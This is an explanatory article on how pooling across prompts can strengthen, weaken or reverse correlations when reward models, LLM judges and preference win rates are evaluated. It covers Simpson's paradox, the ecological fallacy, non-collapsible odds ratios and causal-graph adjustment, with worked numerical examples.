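# When Pooling Reverses Correlations in Reward Model and Preference Evaluation

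## What the scores are and how grouping can reverse a correlation

People who build language models use automatic scores to decide which responses are good. To check whether a score is reliable, they usually compare it with human ratings over many prompts and report one correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Each prompt has several responses, which form a group. The correlation across all responses can be stronger or weaker than the correlation within any one group, and sometimes it has the opposite sign. Statisticians have described effects of this kind since 1899, mostly under the name Simpson's paradox.

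### Prompts, responses and four measurements

The scores come in a table with one row per response. For example, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses the HelpSteer data set, whose validation part has 378 prompts with four responses each. A single annotator rated each response for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Researchers may also record each response's length, its log-likelihood and its score from a reward model.

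A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A response's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so longer texts tend to have lower totals, and researchers often divide by length before comparing texts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and a per-byte version of this measure, taken relative to a panel of language models. The data are 2,400 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, and all 4,800 responses enter a single coefficient.

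A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data are usually pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of a − reward of b))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that people prefer a. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73 percent. Because only the difference matters, adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out. Such a constant is called a prompt offset. It never changes which response to a prompt ranks highest, but it can give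 a mediocre answer to one prompt a higher score than an excellent answer to another. Some developers instead train reward models on numerical ratings, which do provide information about the overall level of scores for each prompt.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives instructions, a prompt and a response, and writes down a score or picks the better of two responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, so many responses to the same prompt tied. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that judges, reward models and the older automatic metrics for translation and summarization all assess the quality of generated text, and differ mainly in that reward models supply the signal for training while metrics monitor the result. "Scorer"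 here means any of them.

Finally, responses depend on the decoding setting, which is the rule for turning a model's next-token probabilities into text. One part of it is the temperature. Values below 1 shift probability toward the tokens that were already likely, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. Another common part, top-p, restricts the choice at each step to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled their reference responses at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Lower values of either produce text with a higher log-likelihood, so texts generated at several settings form groups, much as responses to several prompts do.

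### Three correlations from one table

An analyst can compute three correlations between any two columns of a table like this. The pooled correlation uses every row, regardless of prompt. For the within-prompt correlation, the analyst first subtracts each prompt's mean from both columns, which leaves only the differences among responses to the same prompt. The between-prompt correlation compares the prompt means in one column with those in the other.

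An invented example with two prompts and six responses shows how far apart the three can lie.

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Ratings out of 10 | Mean length | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 120, 140 | 4, 3, 2 | 120 | 3 |
| B | 300, 320, 340 | 9, 8, 7 | 320 | 8 |

Within each prompt, every additional 20 words lowered the score by one point, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. Responses to prompt B were both longer and scored higher on average, so the between-prompt correlation is +1. With only two prompts, this correlation can only be +1 or −1 if it is defined. The pooled correlation over all six responses is +0.89, and someone who saw only that figure would conclude that raters like long answers. The next section derives a short covariance formula for how the within-prompt and between-prompt parts combine into the pooled correlation.

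### From Yule to Blyth

*Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, published by the statistician Yule in 1903, gives an example. Suppose half of all fathers and half of all sons have some trait, but only a tenth of mothers and a tenth of daughters do. Suppose also that nobody inherits it, so sons of fathers with the trait have it no more often than other sons, and likewise for mothers and daughters. Now mix father–son and mother–daughter pairs in equal numbers. Both parent and child have the trait in 13 percent of the pairs, and 30 percent of the parents have it. So about 43 percent (13 in 30) of the children whose parent has the trait also have it, compared with 30 percent of all the children. The mixture produces what Yule called "a large but illusory inheritance" because parents with the trait are mostly fathers, whose children in these pairs are all sons, and sons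 have the trait more often than daughters.

Yule also worked out that the illusion can arise only if the grouping variable, here sex, is related to both of the other variables. In a medical trial, giving a new antitoxin to the same proportion of men and women therefore prevents a difference in death rates between the sexes from being mistaken for an effect of the drug. For quantities such as length and rating, pooling can create a correlation only if the prompts differ in both average length and average rating.

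Simpson's paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who described an association that disappears when groups are pooled. In his 1951 figures, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces, half the patients recover whether they are treated (20 of 40) or not (6 of 12). Among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients recover, compared with 4 of 7 untreated (about 61 and 57 percent). Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients recover, compared with 2 of 5 untreated (44 and 40 percent). So the treatment seems to help both sexes but not the patients as a whole. The men in these data recover more often than the women, treated or not, and they make up more than half of the untreated patients but only a third of the treated ones, which raises the untreated group's overall recovery rate.

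Neither example contains a reversal of sign, although later writers often cite both as if they did. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits the first reversal to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who set one as an exercise for logic students in 1934. According to Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, the mathematician Colin Blyth coined the name "Simpson's paradox" in a 1972 article. A recent case comes from the first months of Covid-19, when a larger share of known patients died in Italy than in China, even though the share was larger in China within every age group.

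### Robinson and the ecological fallacy

In a separate line of work, sociologists in the first half of the twentieth century often had no data on individuals, so they correlated percentages for cities or states instead. In 1950, Robinson tested this substitution in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, using the 1930 United States census, from which he could calculate both the individual and the group correlations for people aged ten and over.

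| Relation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth | +0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | +0.203 | +0.773 | +0.946 |

By the counts in Robinson's table, 9.9 percent of foreign-born residents were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of the native-born, so the correlation across individuals is positive but small. Across states it is clearly negative, because states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants had settled mainly in places where the native-born population was well schooled. We can't use the state figures to infer whether a particular immigrant was illiterate.

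The two correlations can differ because the individual correlation depends on how many people are both immigrants and illiterate, while the state correlation uses only each state's total percentages of immigrants and illiterates. The same totals are compatible with many different counts of people who are both. Robinson also noted that the size of the areas matters. Merging the 48 states into nine divisions strengthened both relations in the table, although the people in the data were the same.

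The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes an article by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer that traces the name to Selvin in 1958 and the idea back at least to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. The fallacy is easy to commit with language models. Prompts with longer average responses can have higher average ratings even when a longer response to a given prompt would not earn a higher rating, as in the invented example above.

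Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy are closely related but involve different comparisons. Simpson's paradox concerns the difference between the pooled correlation and the correlations within groups. In Robinson's census figures, the sign changes between the individual correlation, which is pooled because it ignores geography, and the state correlation, which is between groups, so this is not an example of Simpson's paradox.

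### Three outcomes under one name

Writers on evaluation use Simpson's name for several different findings. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) even applies it to the difference between a metric computed once over a whole corpus and the average of the same metric over single examples. That difference can arise without any grouping by prompt. Three outcomes are worth distinguishing for someone who has to act on a score.

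In a sign reversal, the relation is positive in the pooled data and negative within groups, or the other way round. This is the most damaging kind of discrepancy because acting on the pooled figure makes things worse. In the example, a developer who saw +0.89 and asked for longer answers would get worse ones. Reversals also seem to be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) in which the probability of a reversal in a randomly generated table was at most about 3 percent. Real prompts are not random tables, so this figure is only a loose guide, but it is a reason to ask for evidence before calling a discrepancy a reversal.

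Much more often, pooling strengthens or weakens an association without changing its direction. The general case, in which the pooled association is stronger or weaker than the association in every subgroup, is called the amalgamation paradox. In Simpson's treatment example, pooling weakens an association to nothing, and in Yule's imaginary inheritance, it creates one where the subgroups have none. Landesberg's judge is a milder case. Across 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each, its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Both are positive, but the task was best-of-n selection, which means generating n responses to one prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. There the judge achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. A team that relied on the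 0.47 would expect too much of the judge. When pooling weakens a correlation, a team may instead discard a scorer that ranks responses to the same prompt quite well.

Scorer reordering occurs when one scorer does best within prompts and another does best across them. This can happen even when every correlation is positive at every level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained several versions of the same small reward model and had each select responses from all prompts together. The version with the highest accuracy within prompts selected a lower-rated set than a version with slightly lower accuracy. Researchers in machine translation have long tested the ranking of whole systems separately from the ranking of individual outputs, and Gehrmann notes that success on one test does not always go with success on the other. Someone who uses a leaderboard at one level to choose a scorer for work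 at another may therefore choose the wrong one.

The pooled correlation can still be the right one to use. Blyth showed this with a guessing game, which Pearl recounts. The game uses data in which some property goes with success overall but with failure inside each group. A player who draws records until one has the property, then bets on success, will beat a player who waits for a record without it. The pooled correlation is the right guide here because a record with the property is more likely to come from a group with a high success rate. Filtering a large pool of responses to many prompts is similar. In the example with six responses, the average rating is 5.5. Keeping the three longest responses raises it to 8, because all three belong to prompt B, while keeping the longest response to each prompt lowers it to 4.5.

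## How pooled, within-group and between-group correlations fit together

The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the between-prompt and within-prompt correlations. The weights depend on how much of the variation in each quantity lies between prompts. They determine whether pooling strengthens a relation, weakens it or reverses its sign. Win rates follow similar arithmetic. Pooling can change odds ratios, and the Bradley–Terry scores based on them, even when the groups are perfectly balanced.

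### Deriving the formula

The difference between a response's length and the overall average has two parts, the response's difference from its prompt's average and that prompt average's difference from the overall average. In the earlier example with two prompts, the overall average is 220 words. The 300-word response to prompt B is 20 words shorter than that prompt's average of 320, which is 100 words above the overall average, so the response is −20 + 100 = 80 words above the overall average. Similarly, its rating of 9 is 1 point above the prompt's average rating, which is 2.5 points above the overall average rating.

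The covariance of length and rating is the average, over all responses, of one distance multiplied by the other. For this response the product is (−20 + 100) × (1 + 2.5), and multiplying it out gives four terms. Two of the terms combine a within-prompt distance with a between-prompt distance. They cancel over the responses to each prompt, because distances from a prompt's own average always add up to zero. The other two give the law of total covariance:

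total covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance of the prompt averages

In the example, this is −13.3 + 250 = 236.7. The negative term is small because lengths differ by at most 40 words within a prompt, while the two prompt averages are 200 words apart. The law also covers yes-or-no data, and Landesberg applies it to records of which of two responses a judge prefers.

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, σ_x and σ_y. Variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself, so it splits into the same two parts. Let s_x be the fraction of the variance of x that lies between prompt averages, which is the between-prompt variance share, and let s_y be the same for y. The prompt averages of x then have a standard deviation of σ_x·√s_x, and the distances from those averages have one of σ_x·√(1−s_x). Writing each covariance as a correlation times two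 standard deviations, and dividing everything by σ_x·σ_y, gives:

r_pooled = r_B·√(s_x·s_y) + r_W·√((1−s_x)(1−s_y))

Here r_B is the between-prompt correlation and r_W is the within-prompt correlation. Robinson published the same equation, rearranged to give the correlation between areas. Torres (2020), in *Describing the Pearson 𝑅 distribution of aggregate data*, attributes the form above to Knapp. The formula holds exactly only if each prompt average is weighted by its number of responses. The weighting seldom matters much. For example, omitting it changed Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy across the nine census divisions by only 0.002.

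The r_W in the formula is calculated from all the within-prompt distances together. It can differ from the average of the per-prompt correlations because prompts whose responses vary widely count for more in r_W. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compares the two approaches on machine translation scores, where each source sentence corresponds to a prompt. Its preferred measure correlates the differences between translations of the same sentence, which equals r_W when every sentence has the same number of translations. One automatic metric for English–German translation scored 0.32 on this measure and 0.22 when the correlations were averaged sentence by sentence. If all but one of a sentence's translations are perfect, a trivial error in the remaining one becomes an extreme outlier, and the sentence-by-sentence average gives that sentence as much weight as any other.

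### What the weights do

If s_x and s_y are equal, the two weights add up to one, and the pooled correlation lies between r_B and r_W. If they differ, the weights add up to less than one. Suppose a reward model's scores vary mostly between prompts (s_x = 0.9), while human ratings vary mostly within them (s_y = 0.1). Both weights are then 0.3. If the correlation is 0.8 at each level, the pooled correlation is only 0.48, which understates how well the reward model tracks human ratings both between and within prompts.

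When both shares are high, the within-prompt correlation has little effect on the pooled correlation. At the shares Landesberg reports, 74 percent for the judge and 81 percent for the reference ratings, the within-prompt part supplies only about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47. A proof by DiIanni and Deutsch helps explain this. It shows that the pooled correlation equals the correlation of the differences between all possible pairs of rows. With 5,000 prompts and four responses to each, only 3 in every 19,999 pairs consist of two responses to the same prompt.

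In the extreme case, a scorer gives every response to a prompt the same score, so s_x is 1 and the within-prompt part disappears. DiIanni and Deutsch give a real example, a metric that uses only the source sentence and not the translation it is scoring. It can't distinguish good translations of a sentence from bad ones, yet its pooled correlation with human ratings was 0.26, higher than that of several genuine metrics.

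### The condition for a sign reversal

The pooled correlation has the opposite sign to r_W exactly when r_B and r_W have opposite signs and

|r_B|·√(s_x·s_y) > |r_W|·√((1−s_x)(1−s_y))

If r_B and r_W are equally strong, this simplifies to s_x + s_y > 1, so shares of 0.7 and 0.4 would be enough. When the between-prompt correlation is weaker, the shares must be larger. For example, with r_B = +0.1, r_W = −0.3 and equal shares, more than 75 percent of the variance in each quantity must lie between prompts.

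A negative r_W doesn't guarantee a negative relation for every prompt, because some prompts may have a positive one that the others outweigh. Simpson's paradox in the strict sense requires the same sign in every group, so the inequality alone doesn't establish it.

An example with three prompts and nine responses meets the strict standard.

| Prompt | Responses (x, y) | Average x | Average y |
|---|---|---|---|
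| 1 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | (7, 9), (8, 8), (9, 7) | 8 | 8 |

Within each prompt, y falls by one whenever x rises by one, so r_W = −1. The prompt averages of x and y rise together, so r_B = +1. The variance of x is 2/3 within prompts and 6 between them, so the between-prompt share is 6 / 6.67 = 0.9. The same is true of y. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8.

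Now move the prompts closer together without changing the pattern inside them.

| Distance between neighbouring averages | Between share of x and y | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |

The pooled correlation changes sign when the between-group share passes one half. If only the group averages of y move closer together, the between-group share of x stays at 0.9 and the sign changes later, when the share of y falls below 0.1.

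The pooled correlation therefore depends partly on the choice of test prompts. Adding some very easy and some very hard prompts to a test set usually increases the share of variance in human ratings that lies between prompts. The pooled correlation can then change even though the scorer ranks responses to the same prompt as well as before. This makes pooled correlations from different prompt sets hard to compare.

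### Averaging alone doesn't reverse a correlation

Averages of independent draws from a single population have the same correlation as the individual draws, so averaging alone does not explain the distorted correlation in Robinson's figures for states.

Suppose x and y have a correlation of ρ in the population, and an analyst draws m pairs independently and averages them. The standard deviations of the two averages are σ_x/√m and σ_y/√m. The covariance of the averages is a sum of m² covariances, divided by m². Each of these pairs the x of one draw with the y of the same or another draw. Separate draws are independent, so only the m covariances that pair a draw with itself differ from zero, and the total is m·cov(x, y)/m², or cov(x, y)/m. Therefore:

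correlation of averages = (cov(x, y)/m) / (σ_x·σ_y/m) = ρ

Torres checked this by simulation with a population correlation of 0.7, dividing 512 scores into groups of between 2 and 128 and repeating this 100,000 times for each group size. The results matched the theory. Torres also divided fixed sets of scores into groups at random in many ways. The correlation of the group averages was then slightly too low on average, by about 0.012 for a correlation of 0.7 and 16 groups. This kind of bias shrinks the correlation towards zero but does not change its sign.

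Averaging leaves fewer data points, so chance alone can produce the wrong sign. If the true correlation is 0.1, 16 averages will show a negative correlation more than a third of the time. *Investigating the ecological fallacy through sampling distributions constructed from finite populations* (2024) found that a given number of averages estimates a correlation about as precisely as the same number of individual scores. Turning 200 scores into 50 averages therefore gives roughly the precision of 50 scores.

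Averaging is risky when groups differ systematically, because it removes individual variation and leaves the differences between groups intact. *Unravelling Ecological Analysis* (Steel, Tranmer and Holt, 2006) examines 1,711 districts in the 1991 census of Adelaide, each with about 450 people aged 15 or over. The incomes of people in the same district were only slightly correlated (0.05), yet the variance of the district averages was 23 times what it would have been if people had been assigned to districts at random.

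In an invented example, averaging more responses per prompt reverses the sign of the correlation. Suppose systematic differences between prompts account for 5 percent of the variance in x and in y, with a correlation of −1 between the x and y differences. The other 95 percent varies independently from response to response, with a correlation of +0.5 between x and y. The pooled correlation over single responses is then about +0.43. The expected correlation between prompt averages is about +0.24 with 4 responses per prompt, close to zero with 10, and −0.76 with 100. So a between-prompt correlation computed from a few responses per prompt still partly reflects the within-prompt correlation, and it may change as the number of responses grows.

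Selection can also make the correlation between group averages differ from the correlation in the individual data. If an analyst keeps only the prompts whose average x and average y add up to roughly the same total, the remaining averages will be negatively correlated even if x and y are unrelated. Grouping responses by their total similarly produces a negative correlation within each group. In the nine-response example, x and y add up to 4 for every response to prompt 1, 10 for prompt 2 and 16 for prompt 3. Someone who sorted the nine unlabeled responses by total would create the same three groups and find a perfect negative correlation within each.

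Averages for prompts, or for texts from different decoding settings, can correlate in the opposite direction from individual responses. When they do, and there are too many averages for chance to be a likely explanation, either the groups differ systematically or someone has selected them.

### Win rates over unequal mixes of prompts

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Suppose developers compare models A and B separately against the same baseline model, using 1,000 prompts for each, but A receives mostly chat prompts and B mostly coding prompts.

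| Model | Chat wins | Code wins | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 of 900 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |
| B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

B is ten points better than A in both categories, but A leads by 22 points overall because it received nine times as many chat prompts, on which the baseline is easier to beat.

The reversal condition applies here too. Suppose x is 1 for A and 0 for B, and y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The covariance within categories is −0.009, because A does worse in each. The covariance between categories is +0.064, because the category with more A comparisons also has more wins. The pooled covariance is the sum of the two, so it is positive.

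A fair comparison gives both models the same mix of prompts. With 90 percent chat prompts, B would win 66 percent to A's 56. With 10 percent, B would win 34 percent to A's 24. B stays ten points ahead on every common mix, so A's 22-point lead is a 32-point advantage from easier prompts minus a 10-point deficit in performance. Weighting the two categories equally gives 50 percent for B and 40 percent for A. Yuan and colleagues show that, for ratios of this kind, the overall figure always equals the plain average of the category figures when every category has the same number of comparisons or the same rate.

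If every model answers the same prompts, the overall ranking can't contradict a ranking that holds in every category, but it can still differ from the ranking in a small category. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. Requests for help with the database language SQL make up only 0.6 percent of prompts there, so they barely affect the overall ranking. A stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such prompts, which would mean collecting about a million votes in total. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) likewise found that some models do unusually well in particular categories, and that the overall ranking understates this when the category is small.

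### Odds ratios change without confounding

The win-rate reversal comes from confounding by prompt type, which affects the chance of winning and differs between the models. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, warn against confusing this with non-collapsibility, a property of certain measures that can make the pooled figure differ from the figure in every group even without confounding.

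The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. Suppose models C and D answer the same prompts, half easy and half hard, and are compared against the same baseline.

| Prompts | C's win rate | D's win rate | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 |
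| Hard half | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9 |
| All | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | about 5.4 |

The difference in win rates is 0.4 in each half and over all prompts. The odds ratio is 9 in each half, but over all prompts it is (0.7/0.3) / (0.3/0.7), or about 5.4. Both models have the same mix of prompts and the table contains no sampling error, so neither confounding nor chance can explain the drop.

*Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains the cause geometrically. If D's win rate is on the horizontal axis and C's is on the vertical axis, the two halves are the points (0.5, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.5), and pooling them in equal numbers gives their midpoint, (0.3, 0.7). Points with the same difference in win rates lie on a straight line, so the midpoint has the same difference as the two halves. Points with an odds ratio of 9 lie on a curve, which at a horizontal value of 0.3 has a height of 0.79, well above the midpoint. *On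 the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) proves a more general version. For differences and ratios of probabilities, there are always weights that turn the group figures into the overall figure, but no such general weights exist for odds ratios.

When both models have the same mix of groups and the odds ratio is the same in each group, pooling pulls the ratio towards 1 but never past it, because if C has the higher win rate in every group, it also has the higher average. The shrinkage can be modest, as in a randomized trial example from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), where an odds ratio of 5 in each of two equal groups becomes 4.1 overall. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) illustrates that the shrinkage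 grows as the groups' baseline rates move further apart.

This matters for logistic regression, a standard method for analysing wins and losses, because its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios. In the table, the coefficient for C against D is 1.69 without difficulty in the regression and 2.20 with it. Many students learn to detect confounding by checking whether an estimate changes after such an adjustment. *Rothman diagrams* criticizes this habit, and here it would wrongly indicate confounding. Both coefficients are correct, but 2.20 compares the models on prompts of the same difficulty, and 1.69 compares their overall win rates.

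Bradley–Terry scores have the same problem, because the gap between two models' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If the Bradley–Terry model holds within each half of the table, C beats D on 90 percent of the easy prompts and 90 percent of the hard ones. Over all prompts, direct matches between C and D therefore give a gap of 2.20, but their results against the baseline give 1.69, so no single set of scores fits both. A fit that counts all three pairings equally gives a gap of about 1.94, and a different schedule of matches would give a different gap. Frick and colleagues point out that win rates over a mixture of prompts no longer follow the logistic formula, and they fit a new Bradley–Terry model to the mixture to get an overall leaderboard.

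The choice between refitting and averaging the scores for each prompt can change which model comes first. Suppose one model leads another by 6 points on the Bradley–Terry scale on 30 percent of prompts and trails by 1 point on the rest. Its average lead is 1.1 points, but it wins only 49 percent of the comparisons, so refitting ranks it second. A 6-point lead already means winning more than 99 percent of the time, so a larger lead could add almost nothing to the win rate.

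## Choosing the right comparison with a causal graph

The formulas above show how much a pooled figure can differ from the within-group figures, but not which a developer should act on. That depends on how the groups arose. The within-group figures are usually the right ones if the grouping variable influenced the choice under study, while the pooled figure is usually right if the choice influenced the grouping variable. Causal graphs make these assumptions explicit, and developers can apply a rule to the graph to decide when to compare within groups.

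### One table with two right answers

The best-known demonstration is in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981). *Comment* (Christensen, 2014) reprints the counts, which cover 80 cases in two groups of 40.

| Group | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
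| Both groups | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Suppose group 1 is men and group 2 is women. In each sex, the recovery rate is ten percentage points lower among patients who took the drug than among those who didn't. The drug looks helpful overall only because three-quarters of the patients who took it were men, and men recover more often with or without it. A doctor should therefore not prescribe it. A doctor who followed the pooled figure would refuse the drug to any patient known to be a man or known to be a woman, but give it to a patient whose sex was unknown, which Novick called a ridiculous conclusion.

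In the second story, the same counts describe plants. White seeds replace the drug, black seeds replace no drug, and high yield replaces recovery. Group 1 is now tall plants and group 2 is short plants. The seed affects the plant's height: 30 of the 40 white seeds grew into tall plants, compared with 10 of the 40 black seeds. Overall, 50 percent of white seeds and 40 percent of black seeds give a high yield, so the farmer should plant white. Pearl uses a medical version in which group 1 has normal blood pressure after treatment and group 2 has low blood pressure. If the drug helps patients recover by normalizing their blood pressure, the doctor should prescribe it.

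The doctor and the farmer have identical counts, so no statistical test could have shown that they should use different rows of the table. Lindley and Novick explained the difference by exchangeability, which roughly means that a new case can be treated as one more member of the group used to predict it. They considered a causal explanation but set it aside because they thought causation was poorly defined. According to Pearl, Lindley later regretted this. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, likewise treats the paradox as a problem of choosing which variables to adjust for, and warns against choosing them by statistical criteria.

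### Arrows, paths and the back-door rule

A causal graph has one point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If X is the choice and Y is the outcome, a third variable Z can lie between them in three ways.

| Role of Z | Graph | Example | What happens when Z is held fixed |
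|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X ← Z → Y | Sex affects both who takes the drug and who recovers | An association that X did not cause disappears |
| Mediator | X → Z → Y | The drug changes blood pressure, which affects recovery | The part of X's effect that passes through Z disappears |
| Collider | X → Z ← Y | X and Y both affect whether a case enters the data | An association appears that X did not cause |

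Holding Z fixed means comparing only cases with the same value of Z, as stratifying does. Colliders are the least intuitive of the three. Suppose someone tosses two independent fair coins and records only the tosses with at least one tail. In the records, the second coin always shows tails when the first shows heads, but only half the time when the first shows tails. The coins are therefore related in the records, although neither affects the other.

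The effect of X on Y travels along paths whose arrows all lead from X to Y. A back-door path starts with an arrow into X, and it can carry an association that X did not produce. Under the back-door rule, adjusting for Z gives the causal effect if two conditions hold:

- X does not affect Z, directly or indirectly.
- Holding Z fixed blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

Holding a confounder or an intermediate variable fixed blocks the path through it. A collider blocks its path when left alone, and the path opens if an analyst holds the collider, or something it affects, fixed. If both conditions hold, the adjustment formula is:

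P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The expression do(X) means that someone sets X rather than observing it. The formula weights each group's outcome rate by the group's share of the whole population. In the example with men and women, each share is one half. The recovery rate is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 percent if everyone takes the drug and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 percent if nobody does. The pooled rates differ because they weight men and women by their shares of the treated or untreated patients, and men make up 75 percent of the treated patients but only 25 percent of the untreated ones.

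With blood pressure as the third variable, the graph has no back-door path, so there is nothing to adjust for and the drug's benefit is the pooled ten points. This is the net of two effects. The drug raises the share of patients with normal blood pressure from 25 to 75 percent, which alone would raise recovery from 40 to 60 percent. It also lowers recovery by ten points at any given blood pressure, which brings the rate down to 50 percent. This split assumes that nothing else affects both blood pressure and recovery. A chemist trying to improve the drug would want to know both effects, but the doctor only needs the total.

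The same counts could describe a test of an instruction that tells a language model to include a worked example, with rater approval in place of recovery. Developers should drop the instruction if group 1 is easy prompts and they had used it mostly on those. They should keep it if group 1 is long responses and the instruction makes responses longer.

Pearl's version of the sure-thing principle explains why the two cases differ. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must also make it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the groups. A drug doesn't change anyone's sex, so it can't harm both men and women and still help patients as a whole. But it can change how many patients have normal blood pressure, so the principle doesn't apply when patients are grouped by their blood pressure after treatment.

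Checking that Z came before X isn't enough to justify adjusting for Z. Suppose one hidden cause affects both X and Z, and another affects both Z and Y. Z is then a collider on the path between the hidden causes, so adjusting for it introduces bias, even if Z came first and X doesn't affect it. Adjusting for every available variable is also unsafe. Pearl gives a graph with five extra variables in which adding them to the analysis one at a time can reverse the sign of the association between X and Y at each step, and the correct answer alternates between the pooled and the stratified data.

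More data of the same kind would not show which graph is right, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the mediator graph could have produced any data that the confounder graph produces. An experiment can help, because assigning X at random removes every arrow into it. This is often easy with language models. Developers can generate responses to the same prompts with and without an instruction, so they don't have to guess why some prompts received it.

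### Four graphs that arise in evaluation

In the first graph, Landesberg draws arrows from both the prompt and the quality of the individual response to the judge's score and the reference rating. The score doesn't cause the rating. They agree partly because some prompts get better responses than others, and partly because the judge can tell good responses from bad. Stratifying by prompt removes the first source of agreement and leaves the second, which is what best-of-n selection uses. "Prompt" here means anything that shifts all the responses to a prompt together, such as difficulty or topic. Landesberg's data, described earlier, fit this graph.

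In the second graph, length lies between content and reward, and the right adjustment depends on the question. Adding an explanation to a response makes it longer, and the explanation, the extra length or both may change the reward. If the question is how the explanation changes the reward, length is a mediator, and stratifying by length removes any effect that passes through length. If the question is whether length itself raises the reward, content is a confounder because it affects both length and reward, so the right comparison is between longer and shorter responses with the same content.

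*CoLD* (2025) corrects for length in reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It separates the effect of a step's correctness on the score from the effect of its length, then subtracts an estimate of the length effect. If the prompt also affects both length and reward, length is a collider between content and prompt, so stratifying by length alone can create a false association between content and reward. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this.

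Removing the influence of length can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two such methods weakened the link between reward and length but lowered accuracy on human preferences. On prompts where people favored the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

In the third graph, the decoding setting is a common cause of log-likelihood and reward. Changing the temperature, for example, changes both how probable the texts are and how well they score. If we stratify by setting, we block this path and keep only the relation among texts sampled in the same way. That relation may exist because fluent text is both more probable and better rewarded. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) argues that log-likelihood and reward can be positively related among individual texts even when their averages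 over whole collections of texts are negatively related. The positive relation is an assumption, which should hold if the reward reflects quality and the language model's probabilities are well calibrated.

A developer choosing among texts sampled at one temperature needs the relation between likelihood and reward at that temperature. To choose the temperature, the developer should compare the average reward at each temperature without holding likelihood fixed, because temperature affects likelihood.

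In the fourth graph, someone keeps a response only if its combined score is high, which makes selection a collider. Suppose translations are scored 1, 2 or 3 for accuracy and for fluency, and all nine combinations are equally common, so the two scores are unrelated. If an editor keeps only the translations with a total of at least 5, three combinations remain: (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3). Their correlation is −0.5. The editor has in effect stratified the data before analysis, and further stratifying will not restore the original relation. Recovering it requires the discarded translations or a good model of how the editor chose.

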